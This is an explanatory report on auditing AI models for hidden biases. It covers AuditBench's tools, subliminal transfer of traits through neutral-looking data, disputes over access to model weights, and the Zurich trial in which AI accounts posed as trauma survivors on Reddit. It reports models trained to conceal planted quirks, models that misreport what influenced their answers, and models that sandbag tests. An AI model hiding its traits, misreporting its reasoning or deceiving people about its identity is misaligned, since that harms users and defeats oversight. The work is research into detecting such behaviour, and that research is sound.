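An auditor with a chat window can ask a model the same question about two parties, invent scenarios or ask what it is hiding, but a model's account of itself is poor evidence. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven leading models questions that came with a user's suggested answer, then removed the suggestion to see whether the answers changed. Nine models acknowledged the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The other two acknowledged it more often, but also in many cases where it had made no difference. Models that can't reliably report the influence of a sentence in the prompt are unlikely to report the influence of their training accurately.

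A chat model normally receives a conversation divided into turns, but some interfaces let an auditor change that format. The auditor can write the first words of the model's reply, have the model continue plain text with no turns, or have it write the user's next message. A model that has learned not to admit its bias as an assistant may reveal more in these formats. One AuditBench model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs.

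An interface can also return the numerical scores behind an answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measured how well an auditing program detects manipulation in models that make yes-or-no predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the predictions, the program got about 0.5 however much data it had. Adding the score behind each prediction raised the result by 0.08, and adding all three of the model's internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

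A fine-tuning interface lets a customer submit examples and use a version of the model trained on them, while the weights stay with the company. Auditors can use it to test how training on a body of text changes the commercial model itself, so they don't need a proxy. They could also try to train their version to answer candidly, although the company controls the training procedure and may not disclose it. AuditBench did not test this level of access.

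Even without a fine-tuning interface, an auditor can train a separate "student" model on the suspect model's replies and question the student. In one comparison in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor described the hidden trait at least partly correctly in 78% of samples from students and 38% from the original models. In another, exact identifications were more common with the original models (62%) than with the students (49%).

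An auditor who has the weights can also examine a model's internal activity as it produces an answer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity into components, many of which match recognisable topics. A logit lens shows which words the model would predict from its activity partway through. The auditor can also steer the model by changing the activity, for example by adding the typical difference between its activity during honest replies and during dishonest ones. An activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's activity in words.

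The table shows how often AuditBench's auditor succeeded with some of these tools, in addition to ordinary chat.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Control over the format, which the auditor used by itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| A second AI model writes many varied openings for the reply | 51.6% |
| A second AI model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
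| A second AI model writes many varied plain texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use the model's internal activity helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat. Extra information can distract an auditor. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false confessions.

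These rates depend on the auditor as well as its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of tools to matter less as auditors become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Results with the sparse autoencoder show what a better auditor might gain. On the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder picked out components related to AI governance. This prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy, and its success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and the two best tools that didn't read internal activity raised it to 15.

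An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the cause of a bias. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. They found that questioning the models revealed nothing unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, but an AI model that screened the training data flagged suspicious examples.

### False alarms

AuditBench's success rates measure how often the auditor found a planted quirk, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* tests a Llama model that was not trained to have a quirk, so the right answer was "no hidden quirk". The blind auditor gave that answer in about half of its attempts with two of the prompts, but in only 8% when the model had to answer a direct question about hidden aims. It usually reported a vague goal of maximising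 user engagement instead.

Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden bias, and an audit flags 58% of the biased models and half of the clean ones. It would flag about 6 biased models and 45 clean ones, so only 12% of the flagged models would be biased. Real auditors could improve that figure by discounting vague accusations such as the one about engagement. But a regulator who relied on such an audit would need to know its false-alarm rate, which a planted-bias test can measure only if it includes clean models.

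### Traits that pass through neutral-looking data

Reading the training data can reveal the cause of a slant only if the cause is visible there. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

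Gisler and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, while an AI judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training another copy on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically distinguishable from zero for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

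One explanation is that the instruction to love owls also slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write. When a student that starts with the same weights learns to write those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction to the teacher's, and it acquires the preference too. To test how much of the signal lies in the frequency of each number, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia, a family of small models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, but in another family, OLMo, only 5% to 36% did.

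### When subliminal learning occurs

The effect is usually strong only when the teacher and student are closely related. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same weights. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student could even pick up some of a teacher's skill at counting letters from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but not when the two came from different base models.

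Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students under many settings. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical size of their increase.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
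| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require the same starting weights, but it is much weaker without them. In the last row, 774 students beat every control, whereas chance would rarely have produced more than 229. A single comparison between two unrelated models, such as the one in *Beyond Owls*, could easily miss an effect that small.

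The training method also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student model's answers named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the training prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, which is evidence against LoRA as the whole explanation, but the effect is clearly fragile.

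Biases may pass between models with fewer restrictions through ordinary prose than through numbers. Draganov and colleagues, whose work several of these studies build on, had teacher models write concise answers to a wide range of questions, then filtered out mentions of the bias. The remaining text still passed biases, including attitudes towards political figures, between different model families.

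Subliminal learning could affect commercial products because developers often train new models on the output of existing ones. A slant that persists across several versions of a chatbot might therefore come from training each version on text that an earlier one wrote, rather than from a standing policy or slanted articles. No one has shown this for a political slant in a commercial model.

### Auditing data that looks clean

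Deleting the obvious words from training doesn't necessarily stop a student model from learning a bias. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) removed the names of commercial entities from what students learned to predict. The probability that a student would produce the removed name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because related words carried the preference. Which audits work depends on how the model carries the trait. Searching the finished student for unusually probable words can reveal a preference for a name, but none of the four kinds of audit that Madl tried detected a tendency to agree with users.

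Statistics on a whole dataset can reveal a bias that no single example shows. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each answer in a dataset into numbers that represent its meaning. They subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same question, averaged the differences and looked for the nearest words in a large list of topics. The hidden biases concerned subjects such as Ronald Reagan, Stalin and Catholicism. When they knew which model had written the data, their best method found a word related to the bias in 97% of cases and gave a false match in 7%. When they didn't, the best rates were 57% and 11%.

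Their method finds the topic of a bias but not its direction, so data biased towards Reagan can look like data biased against him. Their datasets also had a single bias throughout, which is easier to find than a bias in a small part of a commercial training set.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used the model as well as the data. They looked for the system prompt s that would make the answers in the dataset most probable, which means minimising

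loss(s) = average of −log p(answer | question, s)

where p is the probability that the unaltered model gives the answer after receiving the prompt and the question. In theory, the instruction that the teacher originally received has the lowest loss.

The method finds a string of numbers that works as a prompt, has the model put it into words, and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. It recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed prompts after seeing examples from the data and the scores of earlier attempts, named the animal in none of 20. The first method needs the model's weights, so outside auditors could not run it if a company published its training data but withheld its model.

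Finding no bias when reading the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has no slant, particularly if another model wrote part of the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where synthetic data comes from and testing the model that produced it, which would require developers to keep and share records of the data's origin.

### The argument over access to weights

Auditors have the strongest case for getting a model's weights when they need to establish a cause. With the weights, they can compare versions, switch off parts of the model, retrain it and run methods such as that of Hu and colleagues. Casper and colleagues, whom Lamerton and Roger cite, argue that rigorous audits need more than access to outputs. In another blind exercise, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe, output access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

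Companies can reply that leaked weights can't be recalled, and that anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. The weights also contain most of the value of an expensive training run, and the training data may reveal sources and methods that competitors would like to copy. These are good reasons to control the weights closely, but an auditor could still run tests on the company's own computers and take away only the results.

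In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that didn't, which gives companies a further argument for withholding model weights. But this doesn't show that a public chat window is enough for an audit. The best tool had the model continue plain text with no chat format, which users of an ordinary chatbot can't do. A company could offer that function, and the scores behind each answer, without releasing the weights.

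An interface that gives auditors a model's full word probabilities would also help a competitor copy the model. Tang and colleagues found that student models learned more consistently, and with less training, from a teacher model's full word probabilities than from its text alone. The company could limit this risk by giving only approved auditors access to the interface and restricting the number of requests.

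The evidence suggests that auditors detect a slant better when they have more control over the model's input and output and better ways to generate test questions. Proving where the slant came from is more likely to require the weights or the training data. Neither AuditBench nor the exercise by Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could trace an unplanned slant in a commercial product to its source.

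### From a planted bias to an unintended slant

Planted biases can be easier to find than slants that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model, while a tendency that emerges from all of its training may be more diffuse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that the method of planting also matters. They found that some existing model organisms had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation or reason naturally. When they retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, the models that regained the most general ability were also those in which a logit lens became better at revealing the hidden rule.

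In other ways, planted biases are harder to find than unintended ones. Researchers train their models to conceal the planted behaviour, while a chatbot with an unintended slant has probably not been trained to hide it. An auditor checking for political slant also knows roughly what to ask about, such as abortion, taxes and the main parties. AuditBench's auditor had to discover that the subject was AI regulation before it could test the model's views on it. Its 35.5% success rate therefore does not show how often an ordinary political audit would succeed.

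Researchers who plant a bias also know how a model without it should behave. One of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted was to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women than in men with the same symptoms, which a clean model shouldn't do. Political slant is harder to judge because people disagree about what a neutral answer on a topic like abortion would be, so two auditors could measure the same output and reach different verdicts.

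Blind audits would be more informative about political slant if researchers planted mild slants of known size and recorded the smallest one an auditor could find. Wang and colleagues describe a way to vary the strength, by mixing the weights of the original model and the altered one:

mixed weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

The bias is absent at q = 0 and at full strength at q = 1. It may not grow in proportion to q, so researchers would have to measure it at each setting.

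No human readers took part in these audits, so even a correct detection doesn't show whether the slant changes anyone's opinion. But each biased model, unlike a commercial product, has a twin that is identical except for the added training. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the biased model or its twin for several weeks, then compare their opinions. The twin would be a nearly ideal baseline for measuring the effect of a known slant, both at strengths auditors tend to catch and at strengths they tend to miss.

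## Who is able and allowed to run independent tests

To test whether a model changes people's minds, researchers need people to read what it writes, and they have to decide how much to tell those people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment without telling its subjects. The team's AI-controlled accounts argued with users of r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million people. Members post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a reply makes the author of a post reconsider, the author can award it a "delta", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for change.

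### The Zurich trial

The team's unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the accounts worked. Software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI:

- The generic version read only the post.
- The personalised version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
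- The "community aligned" version was a model with extra training on replies that had earned deltas in the past.

The system wrote 16 replies to each post, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts then posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers say they read every reply to make sure it was harmless.

| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
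|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Other users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The team randomised posts only among the three AI versions, so only the first three rows are a fair comparison. Those rows show no evidence that profiling people helped. The personalised version beat the generic one by 1.2 points, but the margin of error on that difference was roughly 8 points either way, if the groups were about equal in size.

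The comparison with human users is weaker. People chose which posts to answer and often wrote in a hurry, while each AI reply was chosen over 15 others. The draft partly deals with this by ranking the AI against individual users, and the generic version did better than about 96% of those with a long record of earning deltas. But every post in the trial received an AI reply as well as any human ones. Some posters who gave the AI a delta might have given it to a person who made the same point an hour later. To check, the team would have had to leave a random share of posts without AI replies and count how many of those posters changed their view anyway.

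The team also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped every post that had since disappeared. If an irritating reply made an author more likely to delete the post, the surviving posts would overstate the AI's success. The published rates imply about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced one, the AI's overall rate would be 6.6%, more than twice the human figure. The human figure might also fall if it included deleted posts, so deletions probably explain only part of the gap.

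### What a delta measures

A delta records that someone publicly acknowledged a good reply. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion in the same community, distinguishes three things a poster may mean by it: abandoning the original view, revising it, or conceding a good point without really changing their mind. In an example in the Zurich draft, a user who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gave a delta and expressed thanks for factors they had "previously ignored", which reads more like conceding a good point than abandoning the original view.

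The researchers did not ask posters how strongly they held their opinions before and after reading the replies, and they could not check whether a change lasted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures belief change directly. It records each participant's initial belief, checks whether the belief grew stronger or flipped, and compares the result with that of people who used a static flip card instead of an AI. Deltas have the advantage of coming from unpaid people defending opinions they chose to post. They are a good signal of influence, but they don't measure its size.

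Alpert and Adams also argue in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (2025) that some of the accounts that awarded deltas may have been bots, because Reddit hosts so much AI-generated content. That is possible, but bots would have inflated the gap between AI and human replies only if they awarded deltas more readily to AI replies than to human ones.

The invented identities are a more serious problem for the result. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the AI's comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. About 43% of the comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which the AI didn't have. In earlier studies of human arguments in the same community, most comments claimed no authority. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of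 the AI's skill at arguing from the effect of its lies about who it was, as it could have done with a fourth version of the AI told never to invent a life story. Outsiders can't reconstruct the comparison between versions either, because the released archive doesn't record which model or version wrote each comment.

### Complaints and consequences

The researchers told the community's volunteer moderators about the trial on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. Users learned of it on April 26 from the moderators' post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The community bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. The AI's personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission approved to personalised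 ones without consulting the commission again.

The researchers' instructions to the profiling model also included a false claim that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the trial "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen," as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said the trial harmed the community, whose members might no longer trust that they were talking to people.

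Reddit had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts. It then banned the rest, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. The earlier removals qualify the draft's claim that users never suspected an AI, since Reddit had evidently found something wrong with most of the accounts.

The university's role is less clear. Its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that responsibility lay with the researchers, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the trial afterwards. The committee still gave the principal investigator a formal warning,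 promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before approving experiments on them.

At first the university told the moderators that suppressing the paper would be out of proportion to the value of its findings. Within days, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The draft went offline, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy. The public therefore knows the results only from an unpublished draft with two pages of text and four of figures.

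### Telling participants or deceiving them

The researchers argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They had reason to want a natural setting, because paid participants know they are being watched. But deceiving people takes away their chance to refuse. Facebook faced the same objection in 2014, when the public learned that it had altered more than 689,000 users' feeds to see how emotional posts affected their mood.

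Evidence from other experiments suggests that disclosure would have distorted the Zurich team's measurements less than the team feared. Labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive in Gallegos and colleagues' study, and the voters in the *Nature* trials knew that an AI was trying to persuade them. On r/changemyview, however, moderators would have removed any comment labelled as AI-generated, so the community's refusal to allow such comments was as much a practical obstacle as any distortion of the measurements.

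Researchers may sometimes proceed without consent, under conditions that Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, lists in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The study must pose no more risk than daily life, be the only way to answer the question, and produce knowledge that is worth the intrusion. Afterwards, the researchers must explain what they did and let people withdraw their data. Research inside a community also needs permission from whoever runs it, as a study in a school needs the head's agreement.

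The Zurich trial had no such permission, and Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably took it out of the low-risk category. She admits that an ethics committee might not have foreseen that persona. This matters for future trials because a language model writes its own replies. A committee can approve a questionnaire word by word, but with an AI it has to approve rules about what the model may claim, and someone has to enforce them. The Zurich team read each reply and still let the model pose as a rape survivor.

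A common compromise is to tell people that they are in a study but disguise its exact purpose. The psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene give the example of presenting an experiment on fake news as one about news consumption in general. On a forum, moderators could invite users to join a year-long study in which software might write some of the replies to their posts. Participants would privately rate their opinion when they posted and again a month later, and a computer would randomly choose which posts received an AI reply. Participants would be equally suspicious whether or not a post was chosen, so suspicion couldn't create a difference between the two groups of posts, though it might shrink a real one.

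The drawback of asking for consent is that fewer people would take part. Detecting a shift of 3 points on a 100-point scale takes about 1,570 people in each of two groups, or 3,140 posts in total. The Zurich team reached 1,061 posts in four months. At that pace, the trial would last about a year if everyone who posted agreed to join, and about ten years if one in ten did. A shift as large as the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would need only 170 posts, or about six months if one in ten agreed. Researchers can therefore ask for consent and still detect a large effect, but to detect a small one they need help from whoever runs the platform, or many communities at once.

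### Five kinds of tester

Few of the people who might run such a trial have both the access and the freedom to publish.

| Tester | What they can see | What they may publish | Whose interests they serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and social media companies | Weights, training data, usage records, and users they can randomly assign to different versions | Whatever they choose | Their own |
| Government institutes | What companies agree to show them | Results, within the limits of security and their agreements | Their government's |
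| Contracted auditors | What the contract covers | What the contract allows | Formally the public's or a regulator's, but the company usually pays |
| Researchers vetted under EU law | Non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines | Their results, which they must commit to publishing | The public's; they must be independent of commercial interests |
| Researchers with no special access | Public answers, open-weight models and their own volunteers | Anything, subject to ethics rules and the law | Those of their university, charity or newsroom |

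Companies that operate chatbots are technically by far the best placed to run tests. A company could give half its users a slightly different version for several weeks, survey both groups, and know exactly what everyone had read. But it has little reason to publish embarrassing results. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemned the Zurich trial but also considered it likely that companies are running many more unethical AI experiments with less oversight, though it gave no count. It warned that companies use such scandals as a reason to shut out independent researchers while continuing to experiment on their users.

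Companies can also test persuasion without deceiving anyone. OpenAI used downloaded r/changemyview posts and had recruited testers judge the replies. The subreddit's moderators rightly called this the more ethical design. But testers rating an argument's persuasiveness are judging someone else's disagreement, so the method measures the quality of arguments, not changes in the testers' own beliefs.

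A government institute can afford large trials and has less commercial interest in the result than AI companies do. The UK AI Security Institute supported Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments but keeps most of the transcripts private. Its access to unreleased models depends on the companies' cooperation, which a hostile report could put at risk. If a government body announced shortly before an election that a popular chatbot favoured the opposition, many voters would reasonably question its motives.

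Contracted auditors can sign confidentiality agreements, which lets them see material that companies would never show a university. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits check whether a company is meeting its duties under the Act, not whether it has changed anyone's opinion. A company that can choose another auditor next year also has some influence over how thoroughly this year's auditor investigates.

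Researchers with no special access have produced most of the public evidence on slanted outputs, including the audits of Grok and of state media in language models. They can also run trials with consenting volunteers. For *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six commercial models. Because half of the topics concerned AI chatbots, simply talking to one might have changed people's views, so the team included a control group to rule that out.

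The study compared the shifts with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens receive balanced information and discuss an issue before answering questions about it. Outsiders can use this comparison to judge whether an influence is harmful or resembles what people conclude after careful discussion. The models' influence was substantial. But like the other persuasion trials, this one can't show how often customers discuss such proposals.

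### Requests for platform data under Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was meant to give outsiders some of the access that only companies have. Article 40 requires very large online platforms and search engines to share data for research on systemic risks, which are risks to society as a whole, such as harm to elections. Before the Act, access depended on companies choosing to share data, as Meta did in its 2020 partnership with academics.

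A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator, which vets the application and passes an approved request to the platform. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on requests to the many companies based there. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, applicants must disclose their funding, commit to publishing their results, and show that they can keep the data secure and need everything they ask for. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, researchers may request data that is not in the catalogues platforms publish.

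The portal for applications opened on October 28, 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes the experience of one team that applied for TikTok data that same day. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so they were better prepared than most. The team received a refusal on February 19, 2026. The application had failed five of the seven conditions, including proof of the researchers' status, independence from commercial interests, and data security. None of these concerns the quality of the research question, and a small team without a legal department may find them the hardest part of applying.

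Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 20, 2026, but none had obtained data, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said that the process was improving, and the Commission had met regulators and platforms the day before to help start the first requests. So more than six months after the portal opened, vetted access had produced no findings about opinion or anything else. Even a team that received data that summer would have had little time to analyse it and publish by October.

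Successful requests could show how many people saw a certain kind of post, and when. That is the second link from cause to opinion, which outsiders currently have to estimate. The records don't contain people's beliefs, however, and Article 40 gives researchers a right to data but no right to assign users to different feeds. A team could survey consenting users and match their answers to their viewing records, but people who saw more of one side's posts would still differ in other ways from those who saw fewer. The best data would come from experiments the company had already run.

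Researchers use a separate process for public data, applying directly to the platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of its transparency duties under the Act, including its failure to give researchers proper access to public data. The decision could make it easier to collect public data such as Grok's replies, but it does not give researchers access to X's private records of who read them.

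Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers only services the Commission has designated, which leaves out most chatbots. A platform or search engine with more than 45 million users in the EU is eligible for designation, but the duties don't apply until the Commission designates it. *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, written while WhatsApp was still awaiting designation, lists only Google Search and Bing as very large search engines. Researchers could plausibly request data on AI features inside designated services, such as Google's AI Overviews in Google Search or Grok's replies on X. A stand-alone chatbot would first have to fit one of the Act's categories.

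### Powers over models and the promises of 2026

The EU has a second route to the models themselves. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include those behind the main chatbots. It can demand documents from developers and, if those aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Act allows it to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This is much more access than a university team has and, judging by the blind audits, close to what an investigator needs to trace a slant to its source.

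Influence on opinion is at least partly within the scope of these powers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. But the code is concerned with the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which better describes a model set up to persuade voters than one that is slightly more favourable to a government because of the newspapers in its training data. Evaluating the model would also not test the links that involve the public.

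In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, they and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as a form of self-policing.

Even with excellent access, an evaluator who spends a year testing whether a model can break into computers will not learn how it affects voters. To study opinion, an embedded evaluator would need the company's usage records, the results of its experiments on users and the right to propose new experiments. The contract would also have to allow the evaluator to publish unwelcome findings without the company's approval. An auditor hired only to check internal controls could confirm that a company has a procedure for testing political slant without running the test.

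## Romania's annulled election and the standards of proof in law

Courts and regulators sometimes have to rule on influence before anyone has tested it. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election two days before the final round because of a social media campaign whose effect on voters nobody had measured.

### The ruling of December 6, 2024

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round on November 24 with about 2.1 million votes (22.94%). Elena Lasconi came second with 19.17%. She beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, to the run-off by only 2,740 votes, according to *2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026).

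Two other candidates asked the Court to annul the result. It ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. On December 4, President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. Two days later, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, the Court took up the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled "the entire electoral process" (Romania's Constitutional Court, 2024).

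*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) sets out the Court's reasons for annulling the election. The Court found that one candidate's promoters had misused the algorithms of social media platforms and left off the labels that Romanian law requires on election material. The candidate had also declared a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the declassified notes. The Court also cited artificial intelligence, but the only AI it identifies in Dobrescu's summary is the platforms' own algorithms.

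### From accounts to votes

According to the investigative news site VSquare, the declassified documents described more than 25,000 TikTok accounts, payments of $381,000 and a rise in Georgescu's support from 5% to 23% in three weeks. BROD, a group that studies disinformation in Bulgaria and Romania, estimated in *Undermining democracy* (2024) that his content received over 100 million views in two months. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) traced the coordination of thousands of "volunteers" to Telegram channels. It also noted that the intelligence agencies had not provided concrete evidence for their allegations.

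This is reasonable evidence for the first two links from cause to opinion, that people coordinated and paid for posts and that the posts reached a large audience. TikTok's recommendation system probably multiplied the effect of the coordination, because it shows videos that attract reactions to more people. But videos of a candidate with many real admirers would also have spread quickly, so the view count doesn't show how much the coordination added. TikTok could estimate that by removing the coordinated reactions from its records and recalculating which videos its system would have recommended.

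The evidence for the last two links is much weaker. The rise from 5% to 23% is the difference between opinion polls and the vote count. Most polls failed to predict the result, as did exit polls of people who had just voted, so part of the apparent rise may have been earlier support that pollsters had missed. The rest could have come from the TikTok campaign, anger at the main parties or both.

The number of views isn't conclusive either. About 9.2 million people cast valid votes, so 100 million views would average at most about 11 per voter. In an American experiment that sceptics of AI's electoral influence cite, hundreds of advertisements per voter had minimal effect. But Georgescu was much less well known than an American presidential candidate, and people may be easier to sway about someone they have never heard of.

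The campaign would have had to win Georgescu roughly 350,000 votes, one in six of his total, to put him in the run-off if those voters would otherwise have stayed at home. If they would instead have split evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, about 230,000 would have been enough. A much smaller effect would have changed who faced Georgescu in the run-off, since the campaign only had to take 3,000 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi.

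### Findings that complicated the first account

Iohannis said shortly after the annulment that only a state could have carried out such an operation, and that the state was Russia. Ciolacu said Russian interference had "blatantly distorted" the results, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart*. Later investigations have found stronger evidence of paid promotion than of Russian control.

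Prosecutors charged Bogdan Peșchir, an alleged sponsor of the campaign, with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, as VSquare reported in 2025. They charged Georgescu with six offences, none of them for the TikTok campaign itself. By October 2026 he was involved in five criminal cases, and investigators had not charged or questioned any Russians in them, according to Gândul's *Cinci dosare penale, zero ruși* ("Five criminal cases, zero Russians"). That doesn't rule out a Russian role, since a foreign state would have good reason to work through local intermediaries.

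Some of the money that promoted Georgescu appears to have come from the rival National Liberal Party (PNL), which had meant it for the campaign of its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, according to *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* (Neag and Cristea, 2026). Prosecutors opened a case in 2024 after a complaint by the agency Kensington Communication and were still working on it two years later. If part of the promotion began as a rival's campaign, neither Russia nor Georgescu necessarily paid for that part.

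VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, published a study of the case in February 2025. It concluded that "malicious actors" had exploited recommendation algorithms to sway the public, according to Brussels Signal's *French watchdog warns against Romanian-style digital interference* (2025). It also warned influencers that foreign actors could hide behind commercial intermediaries. Ernst, in *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections*, reports that companies with ties to Ukraine had paid some of the pro-Georgescu influencers. Those ties don't show who supplied the money. Three months later, *France's cyber agency warns TikTok manipulation could again hit Romania's vote* presented the same study as having uncovered a Russian operation, a stronger claim than the earlier accounts made.

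TikTok's account of events also changed. In November 2024, TikTok (2024) stated that it had found no evidence of foreign influence, or of a covert influence operation around the election in the preceding weeks. It had removed over 66,000 fake accounts since September. In April 2025 the company reported that it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*. Some of these may have operated well before the election, and they didn't necessarily support Georgescu. TikTok had more data about activity on its platform than anyone else, but it also had the most to lose from finding a problem.

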